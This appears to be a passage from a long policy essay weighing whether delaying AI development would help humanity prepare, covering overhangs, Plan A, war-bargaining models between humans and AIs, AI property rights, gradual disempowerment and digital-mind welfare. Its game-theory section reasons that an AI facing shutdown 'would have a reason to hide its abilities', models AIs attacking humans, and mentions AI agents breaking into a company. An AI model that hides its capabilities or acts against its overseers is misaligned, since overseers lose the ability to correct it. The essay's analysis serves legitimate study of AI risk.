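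Suppose that a year now is worth v₀ = 1 unit and a year at the end is worth v₁ = 10. A ten-year delay then loses 90 units if the end date is fixed and gains 10 if the end also moves back ten years. If p is the chance that the date is fixed, each year of delay changes the expected total by v₀ − p × v₁, so the delay is worthwhile only if p is below 10%. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* gives the same threshold for the opposite case, speeding everything up. He doesn't try to say which kind of ending is more likely. He adds that the end need not be extinction, since the same question applies to the date a permanent totalitarian regime would begin.

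Even the favourable result is tiny compared with the value of making early extinction less likely. The gain of 10 units assumes that no other catastrophe happens during the extra years. If the chance of one is 0.1% a year, ten more years would reduce the expected value of the remaining future by about 1%. That loss outweighs the gain if the future is worth more than about 1,000 years at today's level.

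MacAskill raises a different problem with this way of counting. If humanity has a fixed amount of resources to turn into something valuable, how fast it uses them may not change the total value produced. A pure shift in timing could then be worth nothing.

Ord suggests favouring some forms of progress over others, which could change where humanity ends up as well as when it gets there. He isn't arguing against delaying AI, and he accepts that his proposal might mean speeding up moral and institutional progress and perhaps delaying technology, science and economic growth. Delaying AI alone could be a change of this kind, because parliaments would still meet and children would still grow up during the delay. Critics who say the delay would only postpone the choice have to argue that the necessary preparation can't get ahead of AI.

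### What preparation depends on

Some preparation needs only time. Diplomats can negotiate a treaty, universities can train inspectors, and mathematicians can work on theories of alignment whether or not anyone trains a larger model.

Other kinds of preparation require experience with the technology. Engineers find out how a model fails by running it, and judges work out who is liable for an AI agent's mistakes by hearing cases about AI agents. People could keep studying existing systems during a delay, but they would gradually run out of new things to learn from them.

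Voters and politicians often ignore a danger until it hurts someone, so it may take a crisis to make them act. If AI must become more advanced before it causes that harm, a delay would postpone both the harm and the response.

Suppose a society needs 15 years of useful preparation and superintelligence would otherwise arrive in five. Governments halt AI progress for ten years, starting now. Suppose also that preparation that needs contact stops three years into the halt, when people run out of new things to learn, and resumes when the halt ends. Preparation that needs a crisis doesn't begin until a serious accident one year before superintelligence arrives.

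| What preparation needs | Useful years without a halt | Useful years with a halt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Contact with the technology | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| A crisis, with the halt starting now | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A crisis, with the halt starting just after it | 1 | 11 | 10 |

If politicians act only after an accident, the most useful delay lengthens the time between the first serious warning and the first irreversible step. But waiting for a warning is reckless if the first serious accident might leave no chance to respond.

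Most societies would need several kinds of preparation at once. Suppose this society needs trained inspectors, alignment methods that engineers have tested on advanced systems, and a law that legislators will pass only after an accident. If the halt started now, it would have fully trained inspectors after 15 years, but only one year to write and enforce the law. If it couldn't manage without the law, having trained inspectors wouldn't help much.

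*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) made a rough guess that each year of alignment research would cut the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, from 50% to almost nothing in about 50 years. This assumes that progress on alignment depends mainly on how much time passes. But the paper also notes that the research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. If so, an extra year shortly before superintelligence arrives would be more useful than an extra year now.

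Contact with AIs could also lead people to make a different choice. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Soares, who doubts the plan would work as written. Soares expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development instead. In that case the delay would have done more than postpone the original decision, even without solving alignment.

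### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive because businesses and users depend on it.

If he is right, a pause before AI's effects are visible gives governments more time but not the knowledge they need. When the pause ends, people may come to depend on the new systems as quickly as they would have without a pause. A delay would be more useful after the effects start to show but before too many people rely on the technology. One way to create such a period is to let a limited number of people use a new system for a year or two before its general release.

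Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. He recommended keeping several technical options open, making decisions people could later correct, and choosing systems that still work reasonably well when someone makes a mistake. He also preferred many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite his dilemma without engaging deeply with the rest of his work.

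This last piece of advice is awkward for supporters of an AI treaty, because inspectors can watch a few giant data centres much more easily than thousands of small ones. The concentration that makes a delay enforceable could also make the technology harder to change once people depend on it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares Collingridge's dilemma with several decades of later experience and finds it real but not disabling. Regulators often start late and then catch up. For example, tighter controls on coal power in the United States helped cut estimated deaths from its pollution from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest case of his dilemma, has caused far fewer deaths than its opponents feared. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and a few competent organisations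 ran the plants.

Catching up works only if the damage is gradual and reversible. The article also finds that people have more trouble managing risks that have newly identified causes, depend heavily on how society responds, or come from broad and loosely defined capabilities. The risks from advanced AI fit all three descriptions. The record of earlier technologies is therefore good reason to expect regulators to cope with many of AI's ordinary harms, but not to expect them to recover from a takeover.

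### Room for trial and error

Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, made a related criticism of Plan A in 2026. He thinks it fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for the trial and error by which societies usually adapt. He also thinks people need to develop a technology to understand it. He says we would be in a far worse place if developers had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because researchers have learned so much from later models.

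In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project replies that Plan A would allow more trial and error. Before having to rely on their AIs, companies would have ten extra years to test their methods, rather than a few months at most. They would also publish their research, so academics and the public could learn from it too. The project agrees that a pause at GPT-2's level would have slowed safety research, so Plan A lets companies keep improving AI until it is about as capable as people can control, and then has them stop.

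This is a good answer to the GPT-2 example. It also assumes, as Krier argues, that safety research needs contact with capable systems, so it would not support halting AI development much earlier.

The reply is weaker on trial and error in government. Companies could try different alignment methods under Plan A, but most of the world would have to live under one set of basic rules. Krier would prefer competing institutions that could try different rules. One reader of the exchange observed that compulsory transparency might give policymakers more room to adjust, but would still be a very big change to make at the start. If it turned out badly, two rival governments would have to agree on how to undo it.

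Krier also worries that the inspection system would be better at catching countries that broke the deal than at stopping governments from abusing it. The project answers that a US president can already block the release of a model through export controls, and that Plan A would let the public see what the government sees. Another reader called this argument disingenuous, because using such powers does a president a lot of political damage and might fail in court. The objection is fair, because routine inspections would make the powers easier to use, although publicity would also help people notice some abuses.

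Krier allows an exception to trial and error for a narrow set of risks, such as those in biosecurity. So he and the project agree that people should take precautions when a single mistake could be disastrous. They disagree mainly about whether advanced AI is such a case. Krier doubts that superintelligence will arrive in a sudden, uncontrollable leap or as a single agent with drives of its own. The project says it doesn't expect a sudden leap either, and tends to expect a smooth intelligence explosion lasting months or years.

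A smooth change can still be too fast for trial and error. Suppose a government takes a year to notice a problem, change a rule and see the result. It could correct itself about ten times in a decade but not once in six months. Societies would get those ten attempts without a treaty if Krier is right that the change will be slow, but if he is wrong, they would need the delay he opposes to learn by trial and error.

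### What has happened since Belrose's warning

In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September the AI researcher Nora Belrose replied to proposals of this kind in an essay called *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She argued that a pause would increase the danger in three ways:

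- Alignment research would get worse, because researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 or weaker models.
- A sudden jump in capability would become more likely.
- AI research would move underground, or to countries with looser rules.

She was also fairly optimistic about alignment. Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

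The laboratories did not pause, so we can't know whether she was right about what would have followed. But her argument about research looks strong three years later. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did things that GPT-4 could not have done, so nobody could have studied this behaviour in GPT-4. However, an outside company suffered the break-in that researchers learned from, and seeing a failure doesn't necessarily show them how to prevent it.

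Her argument about sudden jumps is harder to assess. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic didn't follow a long pause, so continued development doesn't guarantee steady progress, though a pause might have made the later acceleration worse.

The AI Futures Project describes the numbers inside a model as uninterpretable for now. One reader of its reply to Krier disagreed, pointing to a reasonable collection of techniques that work from those numbers alone. Access to a model's internals clearly helps researchers, but it has not yet made alignment easy.

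### Is slowing AI possible or unusual?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had already defended slowing down in her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She thought many people who worried about AI had dismissed the idea as impossible or extreme without examining it properly. Societies hold back valuable technologies quite often, and her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccine research. Researchers could also help slow AI without a worldwide ban, for instance by refusing to work on the most dangerous projects or by publishing less about them.

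Grace also questioned whether AI development has to be a race, since coming first is worth little if the winner would probably lose control of its own creation. The company pauses of 2026 support her claim that slowing is possible, because competing developers did stop some of their work. But the pauses were too short to test Belrose's prediction about research moving abroad, since a laboratory could hardly relocate in a few weeks.

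Her argument is a good reply to people who think nobody can delay AI. It doesn't show that a delay would help, because a society can hold back a technology for decades without preparing for it.

### How an overhang builds up

An overhang could cancel much of a delay. During a pause on large training runs, factories may keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. Suppose each year the stock of chips doubles and better methods make each chip three times as effective. After a two-year pause, a company could begin a training run with 2² × 3² = 36 times the effective computing power of its last one. Without the pause, it would probably have reached that level in several steps and tested a model at each.

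At worst, the overhang would let companies catch up to where they would have been without a pause, and the intermediate models would never exist. Bostrom points out that the world would then miss the chance to learn from living with weaker AI. In his most extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run dangerous models, and nobody can govern them any longer.

The jump would probably be smaller than 36-fold. Investors would pay for fewer new chips if companies couldn't use them to train larger models, though customers would still need chips to run existing ones. Companies also learn how to manage huge training runs by doing them, so they might need time before they could use all their new capacity.

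The size of the jump depends heavily on what the pause covers. If governments also froze the number of chips, the jump in this example would fall from 36-fold to 9-fold. If they also stopped research on better methods, there would be no jump, but they would need intrusive rules like those in the MIRI draft.

Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let the largest training runs double in size every three months, companies would take about 16 months to use up a 36-fold overhang. But someone would have to enforce this schedule after political pressure had ended the pause, when enforcement may be hardest.

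Plan A has a larger version of the problem, because it lets computing power grow throughout the deal. Zvi reports that the researcher Tom Davidson calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Part of the project's answer is a promise to destroy the new data centres if the deal collapses. But a country that expected to win a renewed race would want to keep its data centres, so the scenario puts some of them in countries such as Canada and Mongolia, where the rival power could destroy them. One critic quoted by Zvi can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because they were easy targets. Zvi thinks the economic benefits might persuade the voters.

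### Other ways a pause could backfire

Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people might decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Supporters could reduce this risk by naming the conditions for a pause in advance, such as a model that can do most AI research on its own. An early pause could also give governments practice at counting chips and inspecting data centres, which they can learn only by doing it.

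A pause could also hand the work to less careful people. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 40% chance. If the careful developer is two years ahead, it can pause for one year, use the time to reduce its risk, and still finish first. But if it pauses for three years, the careless developer may finish first and raise the risk to 40%. A pause longer than the careful developer's lead therefore has to stop the careless developer too, or at least slow it down.

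Governments might also exempt their armed forces. Military projects would then continue with less openness, more attention to destructive uses and perhaps less competent work on alignment. Bostrom also thinks they would make it easier for a small group to use AI in a coup. Governments could instead allow no exemptions and inspect military sites. Bostrom accepts that an international ban with effective inspections might avoid some of these dangers, but he thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

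People who call for a pause may lose credibility if nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, even if they were right about the risk. Someone who correctly warns of a 10% chance of catastrophe will usually see no catastrophe, and many listeners will conclude that the warning was false. They could guard against this by publishing their probability and saying in advance which smaller events would raise or lower it. Bostrom also notes that a failed campaign may do some good, for example if governments fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

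The table pairs the other dangers on Bostrom's list, apart from those discussed earlier, with possible replies. The replies are not his.

| How a pause or a campaign for one could backfire | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Badly designed rules add paperwork without reducing the risk | Regulate a few things that inspectors can measure, such as large training runs |
| Governments notice how important AI is and race harder | They already know, so a campaign now adds little |
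| Countries cheat, or accuse each other of cheating | Agree on inspections before the pause starts |
| The economy shrinks and people fight over what is left | Let people keep using existing AI |
| Existing AI remains dangerous, with no better AI to help | Spend part of the pause on defences against it |
| Some campaigners turn to violence, and opinion becomes polarised | Condemn violence and propose specific, limited measures |
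| AI companies play down the risks and sideline safety researchers | Fund independent researchers and protect whistleblowers |

Bostrom considers these dangers "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so the length of his list is not a strong argument against pausing. Most of them are objections to a badly designed pause rather than to delay in general.

Bostrom thinks a government pause is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement makes the idea of superintelligence shameful. But a pause without such a movement would have fewer defenders when companies asked the government to end it early. Supporters may therefore have to choose between a pause that is easy to end and one strong enough to last until the preparation is complete.

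## Whether delay makes conflict between humans and posthuman minds less likely

The worst war in history could start before any posthuman mind exists, according to the computer scientist Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2005). He uses the word "artilect" (artificial intellect) for a machine with trillions of trillions of times our mental capacity, and he expects humanity to split into three camps:

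- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. For many of them this is almost a religion, in which humanity is a stepping stone to a higher form of being.
- **Terrans** want to forbid artilects, because such machines might come to see humans as pests.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves by adding machine parts to their brains.

The Terrans know that no human army could defeat an artilect, so they have to act before one exists. De Garis expects them to seize power and kill millions of Cosmists in the hope of saving billions of others. But the Cosmists can anticipate this, so they arm themselves, and the war kills billions. The Cyborgs hope to avoid the conflict by turning everyone into artilects. But Terrans see advanced cyborgs as artilects too, so the more of them there are, the sooner the Terrans attack.

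De Garis had been making such predictions since at least 1990, when he wrote in *The 21st. Century Artilect* that he expected brain-like computers within one or two generations and thought they would lead to the main political issue of the century. But his evidence for a war is thin. He gets the figure of billions by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, which rises from about 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars to between 50 and 100 million in the Second World War. No war since 1945 has come close to that trend. He also says his audiences usually split somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40 on whether to build artilects, but people who attend such talks may not be typical.

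A delay would remove the Terrans' deadline, because they would have no reason to go to war while development was stopped. The Cosmists could tolerate a delay if they expected it to end. If they thought it was permanent, some would probably build in secret, which would give the Terrans a new reason to attack. A fixed end date would reassure the Cosmists, but it would also give the Terrans a deadline again and several more years to arm. A treaty that was vague about whether the delay would end might satisfy both camps for a while, because the Cosmists could expect it to end and the Terrans could expect it to last.

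### Why a side that is losing power might attack now

The Terrans' reasoning is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that leaves both better off than fighting would. They may still fail to agree on one, for instance because each side knows things the other doesn't, such as how strong its army is.

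Another reason is that one side may be growing stronger. It might sincerely promise to keep accepting a modest share, but nobody could hold it to that promise later. The weakening side knows this and may choose to fight while it can still win. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, restates Fearon's result. Let s be the sudden rise in the growing side's chance of winning, and d the fraction of everything that war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, the weakening side will attack when

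s × (1 − d) > d

Suppose humans would win a war against AIs 80% of the time today, but next year the AIs' chance of winning will jump from 20% to 70%. War would destroy a fifth of everything. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the right side is 0.2, so humans attack. Their reasoning is as follows:

- If they fight now, they can expect 80% of the 80% that survives, or 64% of everything from then on.
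- If they wait, the AIs will be able to expect 70% of 80%, or 56%, from a war. The AIs will refuse to accept less, so humans will keep at most 44%.
- Humans might keep everything for the one year before the jump. If they give each year 10% less weight than the one before, waiting is then worth an average of about 50%.

The AIs could try to prevent the war by promising humans 65% forever and keeping 35% for themselves. Both sides would gain, because the AIs can expect only 16% from a war today. But next year the AIs could demand 56%, so humans would be foolish to rely on the promise.

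The result depends heavily on how destructive the war would be. If it destroyed half of everything, humans would keep the peace despite the same jump. If shutting the AIs down destroyed only 2%, a shift of just over two percentage points would be enough to make humans do it. While AIs are weak, humans can switch them off with little loss and have a strong reason to do so before it becomes harder. An AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its abilities.

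### A slower shift and a postponed jump

Now suppose the AIs' chance of winning rises by five percentage points a year for ten years. It still ends at 70%, but humans no longer want to attack. The AIs' best plan for a war would be to wait about five years, when they would have a 45% chance of winning 80% of everything. That prospect is worth 36% at the time, or about 21% today with a yearly discount of 10%. Humans can therefore keep the peace by giving up shares worth about 21% in total. That leaves them about 79%, compared with the 64% they would expect from attacking at the start, and peace remains the better choice in every later year.

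A delay doesn't necessarily make war less likely. Suppose a treaty holds the AIs' chance of winning a war at 20% for ten years, and it then jumps to 70% in a single year. Just before the jump, humans face the original choice between 64% if they attack and 50% if they wait, so they attack, and the treaty has only postponed the war. If an overhang built up during the delay and the jump went to 90%, waiting would be worth only about 35%, and humans would have an even stronger reason to attack. To make war less likely, a delay has to make the shift in power more gradual, for instance by lifting limits on AI in small steps.

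A slow shift may not reassure everybody. It prevents an attack in this example because people give more weight to the good years before the loss than to the worse years after it. Someone who gave each year more than about 96% of the weight of the previous one would still want to attack at the start. If the shift took twenty years, that threshold would rise to about 98%. A slow transition should therefore reassure people who think mainly about their own lifetimes more than it reassures people who give future generations equal weight.

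An advantage from striking first can also lead to war. Powell shows that if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, and being struck first lowers it by f, sufficiently patient sides will fight when 2f × (1 − d) is greater than d, where d is the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth, an advantage of 15 percentage points would lead to war and an advantage of 10 would not. People could use a delay to protect power grids, hospitals and data centres against sudden attacks, and this protection might do more to prevent war than the extra time itself.

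People could also use a delay to find out what AIs want, but this might not make conflict less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer that nothing acceptable would satisfy Hitler. A delay could similarly reveal that some AIs had aims no bargain could satisfy. People would probably still be better off knowing this before those AIs became powerful.

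History offers few close comparisons for the theory because, according to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), large and rapid economic shifts between states are extremely rare. The example also treats humans as one side and AIs as the other, but rival states and companies would own the AIs, and each might fear the others' machines more than its own. A weakening group of humans might then attack other humans, as de Garis predicted.

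### Law instead of shared values

Hanson thinks humans and AIs could live together without wanting the same things. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he reports that when he asked his students what sort of future robots they would like, most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no goals of their own, and said that he should lose all human privileges if he became a robot himself. Experts at a workshop he attended mostly accepted powerful robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

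Hanson disagrees with both groups. He compares the choice to moving to another country. A migrant wants neighbours who will buy what he sells and won't rob him, and doesn't much care what values they profess. While robots are roughly as capable as people, he argues, we should therefore want capable, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once they are far more capable, we would be like pensioners who retire abroad, with little to sell but able to live on our savings as long as the robots respected property. Hanson expects them to respect it more reliably if they settle their own disputes under the same law, since they would then need that law too.

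*Might law save us from uncaring AI* examines why law protects weak people. That protection requires a group with a large share of power to stay committed to punishing anyone who preys on others. Majorities today could often take a small group's property but seldom do. If this restraint comes from something any rational agents would share, humans should be safe among robots, but robots may lack it if it comes from human empathy or conformity.

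Robots could also keep property laws that worked well for them but stop applying those laws to us, especially if human property was easy to tell apart from theirs. European settlers did something similar when they took land from indigenous peoples while keeping strict property laws among themselves.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that a machine that actually wanted us to be happy would be far better than one that only traded with us. This is true, but Hanson's proposal is still useful as insurance if nobody can make such a machine. One of his readers asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law wouldn't also give them other good values. Another thought the law would also have to prevent power from becoming concentrated, because a single dominant robot would not need others to respect its property.

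A delay would help Hanson's plan most when AIs were useful enough to work under the law but too weak to discard it. Many separate AIs could then come to rely on contracts and courts alongside humans. Halting AI earlier would give lawyers time to draft rules, but AIs would not yet have a stake in them.

### A game in which trade pays more than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to develop a similar idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They think a law against building dangerous AIs might be wise if it were feasible, but they ask what people should do if development continues and AIs with aims of their own appear. They focus on moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but would take a serious risk by trying.

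Under present law an AI is property, and its owner can delete or retrain it at will. An AI with different aims would therefore expect its owner to stop it from pursuing them. Salib and Goldstein count deletion, retraining and total control as human attacks. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Each side can attack the other or ignore it, with these payoffs:

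| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore the humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, although each would get 3,000 if they left each other alone. Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion.

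Giving AIs a right not to be deleted might help a little. Humans could still make them work, but would have to treat them less harshly. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which AIs get a payoff of 1,500 by obeying and humans get 3,500. AIs would get only 1,000 by fighting, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, so both prefer this arrangement. But this peace is fragile. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to share. Humans need more than 3,000 and AIs more than 1,000 to prefer the arrangement, so no such right could satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right whenever it became burdensome.

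Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them or their possessions. Corporations already have these rights. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power for its own use, and either side could go to court if the other broke the agreement. Courts can enforce a long series of small bargains like this, but a treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be useless, because no court would survive to enforce it.

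In their model, each side gets a payoff of 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack, so a side that expects trade to continue has a reason to keep the peace.

Salib and Goldstein's calculation treats a distant trade as being as valuable as one today. They say that allowing for impatience would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but this is too optimistic. If each side gives the next trade w times the weight of the present one, even an endless series is worth only 3 / (1 − w). To reach 5,000, w has to be at least 0.9994. With a trade every day, this allows a discount rate of about 20% a year, which is easy to meet. With a trade every month, it allows only about 0.7% a year. They say the payoffs are only illustrative, but the example shows that trade has to be frequent or valuable to keep the peace.

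The more serious difficulty is that AIs may expect to stop needing us. If an AI foresees only 1,000 more useful trades, they are worth 3,000 to it, which is less than a surprise attack is worth. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade helps avoid the commitment problem because it makes both sides richer. Trade does give both sides more to lose from war, which would destroy future trade as well as cities and factories, but this protection weakens as human work becomes less useful to AIs.

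They reply that this could take a long time because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI could earn $1,000 an hour doing research, and a person would look after its servers for $50 an hour. The AI gains by hiring the person even if it could do that job better itself. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If a robot could do the work for $1 an hour, the person would have to compete with the robot. The land and electricity that keep people alive might also become more valuable to AIs than anything people could make with them.

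Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had broadly similar abilities and could expect to keep needing each other. Monteiro and Debs note an argument that trade supports peace only if neither side fears that the other will cut it off. Humans could at first cut AIs off from chips and electricity, and AIs might later be able to do the same to humans.

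War remains possible in the model even when trade is more beneficial, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights would show them that humans intend to cooperate.

This approach overlaps with delay. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. One reason is that a sudden increase in AIs' power would make human promises less believable. If governments actually prevented AIs from doing these things, they would slow the shift in power. A delay would also give legislatures time to pass the necessary laws. AI companies would probably resist these laws, since they would lose some control over their most valuable property.

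### Losing influence without a fight

A peaceful, gradual shift could still end badly. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose nearly all their influence without any AI planning a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures depend on people to spread ideas. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

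The losses would reinforce each other. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies could pay less attention to voters, much as some oil-rich governments already do. Those companies could fund lobbying and media that made further automation seem natural. Anyone who refused to automate would lose business to those who did. Each step might look reasonable, but Kulveit and his co-authors think the result could be permanent.

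The theory of war helps explain why humans might not resist. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one side demands territory that will make it stronger, then uses its new strength to demand more. If each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the weakening side never finds fighting worthwhile and keeps conceding. Humans might hand over their companies, courts and armies to AI in the same way. In the ten-year example above, they avoid a war but end up with 44% of everything and a 30% chance of winning if they ever had to fight.

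A slow shift that prevents a war can also keep people from noticing how much they have lost or from finding a good moment to object.

Whether a delay helps depends on what it slows. If governments limited only the training of stronger models, companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they already had. Under Plan A, for example, most people would be living on a public dividend well before superintelligence arrived. They would have lost the power to strike, and governments would no longer depend on taxing their wages.

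A slower replacement of workers would help more, especially if people used the time to secure other kinds of influence, such as by spreading ownership of AI companies widely or keeping certain decisions for elected humans. These measures would have to survive competition from countries without them. They would also be much easier to pass while governments still needed human workers, so a delay that started after AI had replaced most workers might come too late.

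One objection is that people don't need a job to keep their property and votes. Pensioners keep both and often have a lot of political influence. But today's pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to retire one day and so have reasons to protect the system. AIs that did all the work might have no such reason. Well-aligned AIs could still help people notice that they were losing influence and suggest ways to keep it, so success at alignment would reduce this danger but not remove it.

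### A moratorium on artificial suffering

Most proposals for delay aim to protect humans, but the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed one to protect machines. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he called for a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. If engineers made one system that could suffer, others could copy it, and the number of suffering minds might grow extremely quickly before anyone understood what had happened.

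Metzinger suggests that a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself as a self, has some states that feel bad, and can't recognize those states as mere representations. He offers this as a starting point for research rather than a finished theory, and he wants people to revise the ban as they learn more.

Regulators would struggle to decide what a ban on creating conscious machines should cover, because philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness requires and have no agreed test for it. If regulators banned only projects that openly tried to create conscious machines, very little would change. But if they banned everything with some chance of producing consciousness by accident, they might have to stop most advanced AI research.

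A ban of this kind could still affect the chance of conflict, because people who believed that AIs were suffering might side with them against their owners, giving humans another cause to fight over. But it would not remove the danger of AIs themselves fighting their owners. In Salib and Goldstein's model, conflict depends only on what AIs want and do, so even an AI with no feelings could fight. And if some AIs did suffer, a world that kept them as property might look peaceful to humans while being very bad for the AIs.

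### What experts on digital minds expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

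The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and gave these chances that somebody would have created one by a given year:

| Year | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already considered digital minds likely or important. A larger survey they cite found that AI researchers and the American public also put the halfway point at about 2050, which makes that date a little more credible. But this agreement is still weak evidence, because there is no agreed way to recognise consciousness.

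The forecasts of what would happen after the first digital mind was created may matter more for peace. Participants had to assume that this mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median estimate was that within five years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. Most expected many of these minds to claim to have experiences or deserve legal protection. They thought the public would be divided over whether digital minds existed and would underestimate how much could go well or badly for them. They expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm within a decade, but only limited support for full civil rights.

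A society could therefore face claims from a billion new digital minds before most people had decided whether those minds could feel anything. Human voters could lose control within a few elections if governments gave each of these minds a vote, but giving them nothing might mean ignoring suffering on an enormous scale. Both mistakes would be easier to correct if the number of digital minds grew more slowly.

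Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad. Views were mixed but leaned slightly towards good. Supporters said it would give people time to prepare and might make AI safer. Opponents said it would delay building in safety measures, and that people might create digital minds later, when more was at stake.

The second argument from opponents of delay is that the first digital minds might multiply much faster in 2040 than they would today, because the world could have far more computers on which to run copies. A moratorium followed by strict limits on copying would prevent much of this, but governments would have to agree on those limits before the moratorium ended.

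Protecting humans may also conflict with protecting digital minds. Some participants hoped that alignment would help both, because people would not need to coerce AIs that shared their aims. Others pointed out that monitoring and shutting down AIs might harm any that had experiences. If the expert-level AIs in Plan A's guarded data centres could suffer, humans would be confining an enormous population to keep themselves safe. Anyone who takes the survey's 40% estimate for 2040 seriously therefore has a reason to limit how many AIs people run during a delay, as well as how capable those AIs become.

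## Whether past and present delays were used to prepare

People who ask for a delay usually promise to use it well. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must "make wise use of the time we gain". Scientists and companies have paused dangerous work several times since the 1970s, so we can compare such promises with what happened during and after those pauses. For each pause, we can ask whether the work stopped, whether anyone prepared in the meantime, and whether things then went better than they would have otherwise. The last question is by far the hardest, because we can't observe what would have happened without the pause.

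### Two years to make gene splicing safer

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

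In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

Over the next seven months, the organisers' working groups sorted experiments by likely danger, and a British committee wrote its own report. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, while a few experiments would stay off limits. Nobody had suitable bacteria yet, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his team took about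 a year to develop a strain. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned the precautions into formal guidelines for the scientists it funded.

Researchers then tested the danger by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, in a high-security laboratory. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The rules became looser from 1979, and by 1982 people with diabetes could take human insulin that bacteria had made.

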